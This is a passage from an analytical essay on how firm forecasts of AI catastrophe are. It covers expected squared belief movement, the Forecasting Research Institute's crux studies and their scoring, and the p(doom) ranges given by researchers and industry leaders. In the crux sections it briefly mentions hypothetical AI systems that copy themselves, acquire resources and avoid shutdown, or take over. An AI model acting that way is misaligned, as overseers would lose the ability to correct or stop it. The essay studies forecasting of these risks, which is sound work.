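The squared totals must be equal, because both advisers start at 10%. B just expects some of the change in his estimate to come earlier. The changes have to be squared because otherwise, as the last row shows, someone who gets the same information in more steps will usually have a larger total.

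Most of A's 0.09 comes from the 10% chance that her estimate will jump from 10% to 100%, which contributes 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to make that revision, so people could only ever see the estimate stay at 10% and then fall to zero.

The identity can also help detect people who change their minds too much, though one person's record on one question is rarely enough. For someone who starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin show that total movement, the sum of the squared changes, should exceed 1.64 no more than 5% of the time. Exceeding that threshold would take more than 160 changes of ten points. Too little movement is even harder to detect, because a rational person can approach certainty in many tiny steps whose squares add up to almost zero.

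The test is more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over three thousand forecasters who updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, they moved their estimates 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. News about AI is often only weak evidence about catastrophe, so a forecaster who expects her estimate to move by 8 points may be predicting some overreaction of her own as well as what she will learn.

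### Resilient to what, and by when

Everyone at 10% must expect the same total squared movement, so it makes sense to call one such estimate "less resilient" than another only for a particular date or body of evidence. A commenter on Lewis's essay listed several possibilities: what you expect to learn in the actual future, what you could learn by thinking hard, and what a superforecaster would say in your place. These can give very different answers for the same person. Adviser B expects to move by 8 points in two years, but he might expect to move by only 1 point after another afternoon of thought. If he says only that his 10% has "low resilience", the government can't tell whether he should spend another afternoon on it or wait two years.

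Carlsmith's description of his 5% as "highly-unstable" had this problem. He could have said there was a one in three chance that his estimate would be above 10% within a year. That forecast would have respected the limit on doubling, and readers could have compared it with what happened.

Specifying only a date can still mislead, because how much someone expects their estimate to change by then depends on how much evidence will arrive as well as on how much they already know. Adviser A, like the doctor in Pearl's example, may expect no change only because the decisive evidence will not arrive by that date.

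The government could find out by asking how far she would expect her estimate to move if she could see tomorrow how the first AI systems that outperform human experts behave. She might say 1 percentage point if she has studied the question so thoroughly that little could surprise her, or 15 if she knows very little, although in both cases she expects her estimate to be 10% in two years.

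## Asking forecasters what would change their AI risk estimates

The government could ask adviser A about one kind of evidence after another, but she probably knows better than the government what would change her mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more useful, has developed a way to find this out by asking people for their cruxes. Cruxes are nearer-term questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the final outcome.

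### From an estimate to a crux

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 24 people for about an hour each and published a script for others to use. With one question added, it comes to five steps:

1. Ask for the probability of the outcome, such as human extinction from AI by 2100.
2. Pick an earlier date, such as 2030, and ask what could happen by then that would change this estimate the most. The person must think the event at least 10% likely.
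3. Ask how likely the event is.
4. Ask what the estimate would become if the event happened, and what it would become if it didn't.
5. Check that these two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is, average back to the answer in step 1.

The institute gives an example of someone who puts the risk at 25%. Her crux has a 20% chance of happening. It would be good news, so her estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Her answers pass the check:

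0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

In step 1 of the script, interviewers press for a single number, calling it "rough" or "provisional" if the person hesitates. One interviewee still said only that the risk was between 0.1% and 50%. Someone with a range like that can do step 5 only by going through the questions separately for different probabilities in the range.

The 10% minimum in step 2 is meant to exclude events that would be alarming but that the interviewee thinks are very unlikely. Interviewees still tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and the interviewers later wondered whether they should have set the minimum higher.

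The institute's own studies took some shortcuts. The interviewers often didn't ask how likely the crux was, and later wrote that they should have. The surveys that followed did ask, but they didn't ask for the estimate if the crux failed to happen. The researchers calculated it instead:

estimate if it doesn't happen = (overall estimate − chance of crux × estimate if it happens) / (1 − chance of crux)

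With this formula, the conditional estimates always average back to the original estimate, so step 5 can catch only impossible answers. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% might give a crux a 40% chance and say that it would raise her estimate to 30%. Those answers imply a risk of at least 12%, which is more than her original 10%. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the survey asked them to revise.

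Less obvious mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose adviser B says 10% overall, gives a crux a 20% chance and says he would go to 30% if it happened. The formula then puts his estimate at 5% if it doesn't happen. If he would really have said 8%, his answers would imply 12.4% overall, not 10%.

### Scoring a crux

A good crux has to be reasonably likely and make a real difference to the estimate. The institute combines the two in a score based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is:

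entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The informativeness score is the share of a person's uncertainty about the outcome that she expects the crux to remove:

score = (entropy now − expected entropy once she knows the answer) / entropy now

The institute calls this the "percent of maximum value of information". A crux scores 100% if it would settle the question and zero if it would not change the estimate. The score measures only changes in belief, so a crux with a high score may not matter to any decision.

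The person at 25% has an entropy of 0.811 bits. It would fall to 0.335 if her crux happened and rise to 0.878 if it didn't. Her expected entropy is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits, 0.042 bits lower than now, so her crux scores about 5%. She will probably end up slightly more uncertain than she is now, because the crux probably won't happen and her estimate will then move closer to 50%.

Suppose a single finding will move adviser B's estimate to either 30% or 5%. The entropy of his estimate is 0.469 bits today, and he expects it to be 0.405 bits afterwards, so the finding scores about 14%. Measuring uncertainty by p(1 − p) instead gave one ninth, or 11%.

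The institute calculates the score with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new estimate is from the old one. For a single answer, this divergence can differ greatly from the fall in entropy, as B's case shows.

| B's new estimate | Chance | Fall in entropy | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | −0.412 bits | 0.222 bits |
| 5% | 80% | 0.183 bits | 0.024 bits |
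| Average | | 0.064 bits | 0.064 bits |

If B goes to 30%, he has learned a great deal and is also much less certain. The divergence measures how much he learned, while entropy measures how unsure he is now. Averaged over the possible answers, the two measures are equal whenever the estimates pass the check in step 5. A footnote in *Conditional Trees* wrongly treats them as equal for a single answer too, but this doesn't affect the scores, which are averages.

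### What the interviews found

Of the 24 people interviewed, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. The researchers turned their suggestions into 75 questions, most precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters, whose average estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.25%, took about a minute to answer each question. They later worked for about 20 minutes on each of 13 of these questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

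Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison somewhat favors the interviews. People on forecasting platforms choose questions they find interesting or important, so there was no reason to expect those questions to score highly. The researchers had also picked some of the 13 questions because the same superforecasters had rated them highly in the quick round. Even with a ninefold advantage, the near-term questions from the interviews scored only 1.2% on average.

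The scenario with the highest average score, 6.34%, was one in which AI systems kill more than a million people by 2050 without anyone intending it, and experts then judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the danger. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance, and if it happened, their estimates would be multiplied by 23 on average. The highest-scoring near-term crux, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030.

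One superforecaster accounts for most of that 3.55%. This person put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of the crux occurring at 0.5%, but would raise the risk estimate to 10% if the crux occurred, which gives a score of 25%. Without this person, the average would have been about 0.5%.

The 25% figure also depends heavily on measuring uncertainty by entropy. With p(1 − p) instead, the same answers reduce uncertainty by only about 5%. The figures differ because entropy gives more weight to proportional changes at low probabilities, and this superforecaster's estimate would halve if the crux didn't happen. Neither measure is wrong, but the researchers' choice between them can change a skeptic's score fivefold.

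The superforecasters' answers were not very stable either. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between scores in the one-minute round and the 20-minute round two months later was only 0.03. The person who gave the bank-account crux 25% had given it 1.8% in the quick round. The same person's quick-round answers gave 43% to a question about whether small groups could make pathogens capable of causing extinction. This later fell to 1.2%, though the researchers had changed the question's wording in between. For the questions with later dates, the correlation was 0.99 overall, but only 0.1 to 0.4 for the individual questions with low scores.

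The study gives fairly good evidence that asking people for cruxes produces more informative questions than picking popular ones. Its evidence about which crux is best is much weaker, and McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions in either group.

They also surveyed 11 experts who were more worried, with an average estimate of 17%. For these experts, questions about 2030 scored 0.63% on average, and later questions scored 5.9%. The difference was statistically significant, although only four to six experts answered each question. These experts apparently expect to learn little by 2030 and much more afterwards.

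### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used cruxes to examine why people disagree about AI risk. The study brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

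Skeptics and worried participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk that spring. Eight weeks of opposing arguments therefore moved the estimates very little, and most of the movement may have come from the news.

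To find out what else might change the forecasters' estimates, the researchers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes. They asked for ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four questions. They then took each person's highest score on a near-term crux. The median of these scores was 5.3% in the worried group and 9.5% among the skeptics. The example of someone at 25% illustrates the worried group's median. Both medians are probably too high, because the highest-scoring of more than 30 hurried answers will often be a careless one.

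The two groups had different top cruxes, but each would be strongly influenced by its own kind of expert changing their mind. The skeptics' best near-term crux was whether superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. The worried group's best was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Participants probably took such a change of mind as a sign that important evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but a government still wouldn't know from these cruxes what evidence to look for.

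One crux did more than the others to bring the two sides together. It asked whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated its effect for every pair of one skeptic and one worried participant. These are the estimates of the pair in the middle:

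| | Skeptic | Worried participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The skeptic gave the finding a 15% chance and the worried participant gave it 31.5%. Using a compromise of 22%, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two participants' risk estimates by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. The gap would widen if testers found the abilities, but it narrows on average because they probably won't, which would somewhat reassure the worried participant.

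Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, had hoped that disagreements about the near future would explain more. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that this was the hypothesis he was saddest not to find strong evidence for. The two groups agreed on some longer-term questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about when things might go wrong, and questions that resolve in 2030 can't settle much of that.

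### Firm by whose forecast?

The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found the dangerous abilities, but thought this only 1% likely. A skeptic with those answers expects to move very little, and if the abilities don't appear she will stay at about 0.09%. The median worried participant thought the finding 25% likely. By that forecast, the skeptic's future estimate averages:

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.09% = 0.32%

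The skeptic's own forecasts still average 0.1%, as they should. But someone who disagrees with her about the crux expects her estimate to more than triple on average. Rosenberg and colleagues did a similar calculation for every crux, combining one group's reactions with the other group's probabilities. This moved the METR question from eighth to second place among the skeptics' cruxes.

An expected update is partly a forecast of what evidence will appear, and that forecast can be wrong. If a skeptic expects to keep her estimate only because she thinks the evidence won't appear, the government can ask other people how likely it is to appear.

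The researchers call events "red flags" if they would make someone much more worried, however unlikely she thinks they are. The median skeptic would raise her estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but she gave those disasters only about a 0.2% chance. A red flag like that has a very low informativeness score, but a government might still want to know about it in advance.

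### Which way the evidence points

Forecasters don't always agree on which direction a crux should move their estimates. The question with the highest score in the worried group, 8.9%, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Of the 22 participants across both groups, ten would become more worried if this happened, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

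Even when a crux clearly raises or lowers a forecaster's risk estimate, the reason may be unclear. Most participants seem to have considered what they would learn about the world from the crux, rather than what it would cause. A forecaster might be more worried if the United States passed strict AI regulation, because governments would probably do so only after something alarming had happened. She could still believe that the regulation itself reduces the risk. A minister who saw only her estimates with and without the regulation might conclude that she opposed it.

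Ten-minute answers can also get the direction of a change wrong. In the ten-minute round, the worried group's median risk estimate given the two growing disasters was 37%, well above their usual 25%. When they spent about an hour on much the same question, their median was 17%. They now treated the disasters as lowering the risk, perhaps because early disasters might push governments to act.

To see how much the rankings depended on who took part, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original 11, allowing repeats, and ranked the cruxes again. The worried group's top two kept their places in nearly every draw. The skeptics' top crux beat each of the others in about three quarters of the draws, but the order of many lower-ranked cruxes was mostly due to chance. This test can't show whether the same person would give the same answers again, and the warning about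 early disasters suggests that sometimes they wouldn't.

Very low estimates pose a more basic problem. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." A skeptic's score depends on comparing numbers like 0.1% and 0.05%, which few people have practice telling apart. If a crux doesn't happen, nobody can check whether she would have given the estimate she predicted.

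### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent survey, from May and June 2026, which asked a panel of AI experts for their estimates of the risk of catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The survey defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, so the results are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction.

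| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The speed of AI progress works like a crux. By 2030, experts will have a good idea which scenario is closer to the truth. An expert who holds the median views for 2100 should then put the risk at about 2% or about 10%, depending on the scenario, unless she has also learned something else.

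A forecaster's current estimate, and how firm it is, depend on how likely she thinks rapid progress is. Suppose for simplicity that progress will either be rapid or not, and that three experts all put the risk at 2% in one case and 10% in the other.

| Chance of rapid progress | Estimate today | Average change by 2030 | Informativeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 1.4 points | 5.5% |
| 50% | 6% | 4 points | 6.8% |
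| 90% | 9.2% | 1.4 points | 1.6% |

The expert who is unsure about the pace of progress expects their estimate to move by 4 points, far more than the other two. The first and third experts expect the same average change, but their scores differ because that change is half of the first expert's estimate and less than a sixth of the third's. A range of "2% to 10%" would be accurate for all three but would hide these differences. A survey meant to measure firmness therefore also has to ask for the probability of each scenario.

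The two medians may also come from different experts, so perhaps no single expert would go from exactly 2% under slow progress to exactly 10% under rapid progress.

Both optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt, so the direction of the effect is clearer than it was for economic growth. But the 10% may not be firm even for someone certain that progress will be rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. For them, how governments react to the first disaster would be another crux, and might matter as much as the speed of progress.

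### Evidence that nobody named

A person's best crux gives only a minimum for how much she expects to learn. Other evidence may arrive, and on average it can only reduce her uncertainty further. A low score for that crux may therefore mean that her estimate is firm, or that nobody has thought of a question whose answer would change it much.

Adding up the scores of several cruxes doesn't solve this, because the cruxes may overlap. If AI causes a million deaths, for example, it has probably also shown some of the behavior that other cruxes cover. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked seven superforecasters about all 16 possible combinations of four cruxes. The group's estimate would be 10.7 times its current level if all four happened, and 0.3 times if none did.

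By the time they did this exercise, two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Neither change required any of the four cruxes to happen. The researchers thought the reason might be events in the months between the two surveys, or the effort of thinking through the scenarios. If it was the effort, it changed these two estimates more than most of the cruxes would have.

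One way to allow for missing cruxes is to ask for the total expected movement as well. Adviser B's expected squared movement over two years is 0.01. Suppose the best crux he can name has a 10% chance of happening and would take him to 25%, or to 8.3% if it didn't happen. Its expected squared movement is:

0.1 × 0.15² + 0.9 × 0.0167² = 0.0025

The crux accounts for a quarter of the movement he expects, so the rest must come from evidence he hasn't named. The government could ask him for more cruxes until they cover most of the total. If he can't think of enough, he may still be right to expect a large change, since new AI systems have surprised people before. But he would be basing this expectation on how often he has been surprised, and he couldn't tell the government what to look out for.

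## Ranges stated by laboratory leaders and researchers

Company leaders and researchers mostly give their public estimates of AI risk in interviews, podcasts and posts, often as a range such as 10% to 20% or a bound such as "more than 10%". They seldom explain what the range means, and few people who give such estimates have worked through their cruxes with an interviewer.

Popular lists of these figures can mislead. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the chance of catastrophe as 99%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9% and Scribner gives 99.99%. These figures differ by less than one percentage point, but they put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. For Elon Musk, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10% to 30% and Scribner gives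 around 20%, which could be a separate statement or the midpoint of that range. Many of the people on such lists also gave no time frame for their estimates.

The estimates below come from the speakers' own interviews, posts and writing.

| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | What the form seems to express |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | About 1 in 10, within a factor of three | Personal imprecision |
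| Joseph Carlsmith, philosopher | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, with a low of 0.1% and a high of 40% | Personal imprecision |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Ten years after powerful AI | 46% | Day-to-day wobble |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | None | 10% to 25% | Unclear |
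| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go extremely badly | None | 25% | A single figure |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | 2026 | AI catastrophe | None | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | A ceiling |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | August 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades | 10% to 20% | Personal imprecision and deference to others |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | >10% | A floor |

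### Hinton's gut feeling

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given a range of 10% to 20% since at least 2024. In a 2025 interview that Fortune reported, he first said more than 1% and less than 99%, then "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a wild guess. He repeated the range in August 2026 on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026). Scribner quotes him as saying there that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

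In 2024 Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he gave a range of 10% to 20% to take account of other people's lower estimates. His public figure could therefore rise just because his colleagues became more worried, without any news about AI. Anyone who averages experts' estimates and includes Hinton's range will also count some of those colleagues twice.

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. He also called an estimate of 1% silly, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). He seems much more certain of the lower end of his range than the upper end.

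He also told the BBC that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. His probability range has hardly moved in the last few years. That is consistent if the range covers a catastrophe at any time. If it covers only the risk by a fixed date, such as 2050, it should normally have risen as he came to expect the danger sooner. The timing matters to a government even if the total risk stays at 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35% a year over 30 years, or about 1.05% a year over ten.

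Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

Hinton and Huang disagree about whether to act on Hinton's figure, but they may not disagree much about where it came from, since Hinton himself calls it a guess. The bus example would work just as well at 5% or 20%, so Hinton needs to be confident only that the risk is far higher than people normally accept. That is enough to justify taking the problem seriously, but not to decide how much a government should spend, because a 20% risk justifies twice as much spending as a 10% risk.

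### Amodei's range and his later figure

In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10% to 25%. His estimate includes AI systems going wrong by themselves, misuse by people or countries, and conflicts that AI provokes, so it is broader than Hubinger's, which covers only AI killing everyone.

Amodei didn't explain the width of the range. He may have had no exact number in mind, or he may have been thinking of better and worse ways for governments and companies to respond. At a public event in September 2025 he said 25%, the upper end of his earlier range. He may have become considerably more worried, since the midpoint of that range was 17.5%, or he may simply have chosen the upper end that day. If he had given a best guess in 2023, readers could tell whether his estimate had changed.

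Several speakers in the table think the risk depends on what people do, but none clearly meant the ends of their range to describe different scenarios. Hinton, for instance, told the interviewer in Fortune's report that an AI takeover was more likely if the world kept developing AI for profit, but he did not say that 10% was for a careful world and 20% for a careless one.

### Ord's factor of three

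In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from each of several causes. For unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, he gave about 1 in 10. He wrote that his figures should have the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be too low or too high by a factor of three.

This gives a range of about 3.3% to 30%, with a best guess of 10%. The top of the range is 20 percentage points above his best guess, while the bottom is less than seven points below it. If a better-informed estimate would be either 3.3% or 30%, he must think 3.3% is three times as likely for the average to be 10%. He did not give these weights, but readers don't need them because he gave a best guess.

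A factor of three also doesn't work for someone who starts at 50%, because tripling it would give 150%. Applying the factor to the odds instead avoids this. Someone at 50% has odds of 1:1, so a factor of three either way gives a range of 25% to 75%. For Ord's 1 in 10, the same method gives about 3.6% to 25%.

Uncertainty in Ord's estimates affects how AI ranks against other dangers. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, compared with about 1 in 10 for AI. If the AI figure were three times too high and the pandemic figure three times too low, pandemics would be the greater threat, at 10% compared with 3.3% for AI. His figure for nuclear war was about 1 in 1,000. Even if that were three times too low and his AI figure three times too high, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. A government could therefore trust his comparison with nuclear war much more than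 his comparison with pandemics.

### Christiano's changing numbers

Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning language models at OpenAI, published *My views on "doom"* in 2023 because people kept asking for his estimate of AI risk and getting different answers. The answers differed partly because people were asking different questions.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| An AI takeover kills most humans within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
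| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from a takeover or another cause | 20% |
| AI systems that humans build take over | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

A journalist could truthfully report his p(doom) as "11% to 46%", but this range would show how much his estimate varies with the definition of doom, not how unsure he was.

The other reason was that he gave different answers to the same question on different days. Sometimes he had learned something, but usually the number was just an imprecise expression of a belief that shifted a little. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. In odds, these are roughly 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2, a factor of two in either direction. He advised readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

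Changes of that size can't mostly come from evidence. Augenblick and Rabin's identity implies that a person who starts at 50% should expect her squared changes to add up to 0.25 by the time the question is settled. A move between 50% and 66%, or between 50% and 33%, adds about 0.027 to that sum, so it would exceed 0.25 after ten such moves, which Christiano could make in two weeks without learning anything about AI.

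Averaging several weeks of estimates would reduce this day-to-day variation, as it would Carlsmith's. It probably wouldn't reduce Ord's factor-of-three uncertainty, since Ord could be wrong in the same direction every day. Of two people with equally wide ranges, one may therefore need to average his answers while the other needs to look for better evidence.

### Floors and ceilings

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, posted his estimate after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly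 on track to find one.

His lower bound is compatible with a best guess of 11% or 90%. A government that accepted this bound would have reason to pay 10 units for complete protection against a loss of 100, but could not tell from his post whether to pay 15.

Reporters did not always repeat Hubinger's estimate accurately. The headline of Maxwell's article gives it as 10% instead of more than 10%, and the article adds that this is the risk "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than". 凤凰网科技 credited the estimate to Coxon.

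The added condition could change the meaning a good deal. Suppose someone puts the risk at 15% without safeguards and 1% with them, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate is 8%, so "more than 10%" would be true of the risk without safeguards but false of her overall estimate.

LeCun considers any estimate a wild guess, but he has given an upper bound. Scribner quotes him as calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which can be turned into a number only if one knows how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01%, and Field cites a 2023 post under the heading "less than 1%". These are compatible, since anything below 0.01% is also below 1%, but someone who saw only the 1% bound might think him a hundred times more worried than he is.

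Speakers may also choose a bound to avoid sounding extreme. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully in the press to "sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear in private. A lower bound would let them do this without lying, because someone whose estimate is 60% can truthfully say "more than 10%". Hubinger's post doesn't show whether he was softening his estimate in this way, though its blunt tone suggests that he made little effort to.

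### The complaint about anchoring

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this habit in 2021, when Carlsmith was seeking comments on his report. One of his examples was a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was estimating the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, not of catastrophe. He gave at least 10% "with moderate robustness" and at least 1% "with high robustness". The statement is unusually informative because it shows which lower bound he held more firmly, but it doesn't give his best guess.

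Bensinger accepted that giving a floor can make sense, because it is easier to defend than a full estimate and may be all someone needs to justify a particular action. But he complained that readers remember the lowest number and never find out what the person thinks.

Bensinger also criticized a range given by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. In 2017 it put the risk of a severe, perhaps existential, catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1% and 10% over the next hundred years. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would have said more than 10%. If he was right, the range excluded the view of most specialists. He argued that someone who finds AI hard to forecast should give a wider range, rather than one limited to low probabilities.

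Carlsmith doubted that safety researchers were that worried, based on the specialists he had consulted. He agreed that it was prudent to pay attention to higher estimates, but wanted to keep that separate from his best guess. He pointed out that people can distort their numbers upward to be cautious or downward to avoid seeming alarmist.

A wide range can mislead in both directions. His runs from 0.1% to 40%, with a best guess of 5%. A reader who remembered only the lowest number would underestimate his best guess by a factor of fifty, and one who took the midpoint, about 20%, would overestimate it by a factor of about four.

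Defenders of ranges can reply that a single sharp number misleads even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, lists Christiano's 46% next to Karnofsky's 50% without Christiano's warning that his numbers have only half a significant figure. A reader might conclude that Christiano is slightly less worried than Karnofsky, although Christiano might have said 66% on another day. Hinton's range of 10% to 20% at least makes it obvious that he is not claiming to distinguish 14% from 15%.

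The complaint seems right about people who have a best guess but publish only a lower bound. They could add the best guess in a few words, as Ord did, giving readers both the number and a warning about it. The reply is more convincing for someone who has no best guess, like the interviewee in McCaslin and colleagues' study who would give only a range. If he had to choose a number, he would be making up an opinion to satisfy the interviewer.

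### One person's doubt and a crowd's disagreement

Newspapers often report that "experts put the risk at anything from 0% to 99%", which sounds like one very wide credal range but may only reflect disagreement. Suppose there are two panels of ten experts:

- In the first panel, five experts say 2% and five say 18%, and none of them expects to change her mind.
- In the second, all ten say 10%, but each thinks that better evidence would take her to either 2% or 18%, with equal probability.

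A survey would find the first panel deeply divided and the second unanimous. Yet if you pick an expert at random and ask what she might say once she has the evidence, the possible answers have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in both cases. In general:

total variance = variance between the experts' estimates + average variance each expert expects in her own

For the first panel this is 64 + 0, and for the second 0 + 64, in squared percentage points. A survey that asks only for point estimates measures just the first term. As with advisers A and B, only the second panel gives the government a reason to wait for evidence.

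The largest surveys of AI researchers ask for point estimates. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the same survey that Kauk reanalyzed. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The mean estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within a hundred years was 14.4%, well above the median of 5%, because a minority gave very high figures. These results don't show whether respondents would give the same estimates after more thought.

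One result in the survey suggests that researchers' estimates were not firm. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the broader outcome. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Even so, if researchers had held firm estimates, the narrower question should not have produced a higher median.

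A more recent survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked about catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. In a chart that Scribner published, the combined estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. The decimals come from combining many answers, not from any expert's ability to tell 21% from 21.5%. These figures are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's medians for 2030, which were 1% or less. The institute's survey counted only disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, so much of the gap may come from how the experts interpreted "catastrophic".

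Field surveyed 111 people with a background in AI, about a tenth of those invited, to find out why experts disagree. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers fell into two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Safety researchers mostly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks (an average of 1.57 out of 5), while industry respondents leaned towards agreeing (3.57). However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

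The two outlooks can overlap, since someone can think that the usual estimates are too high and still consider the risk worth worrying about. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

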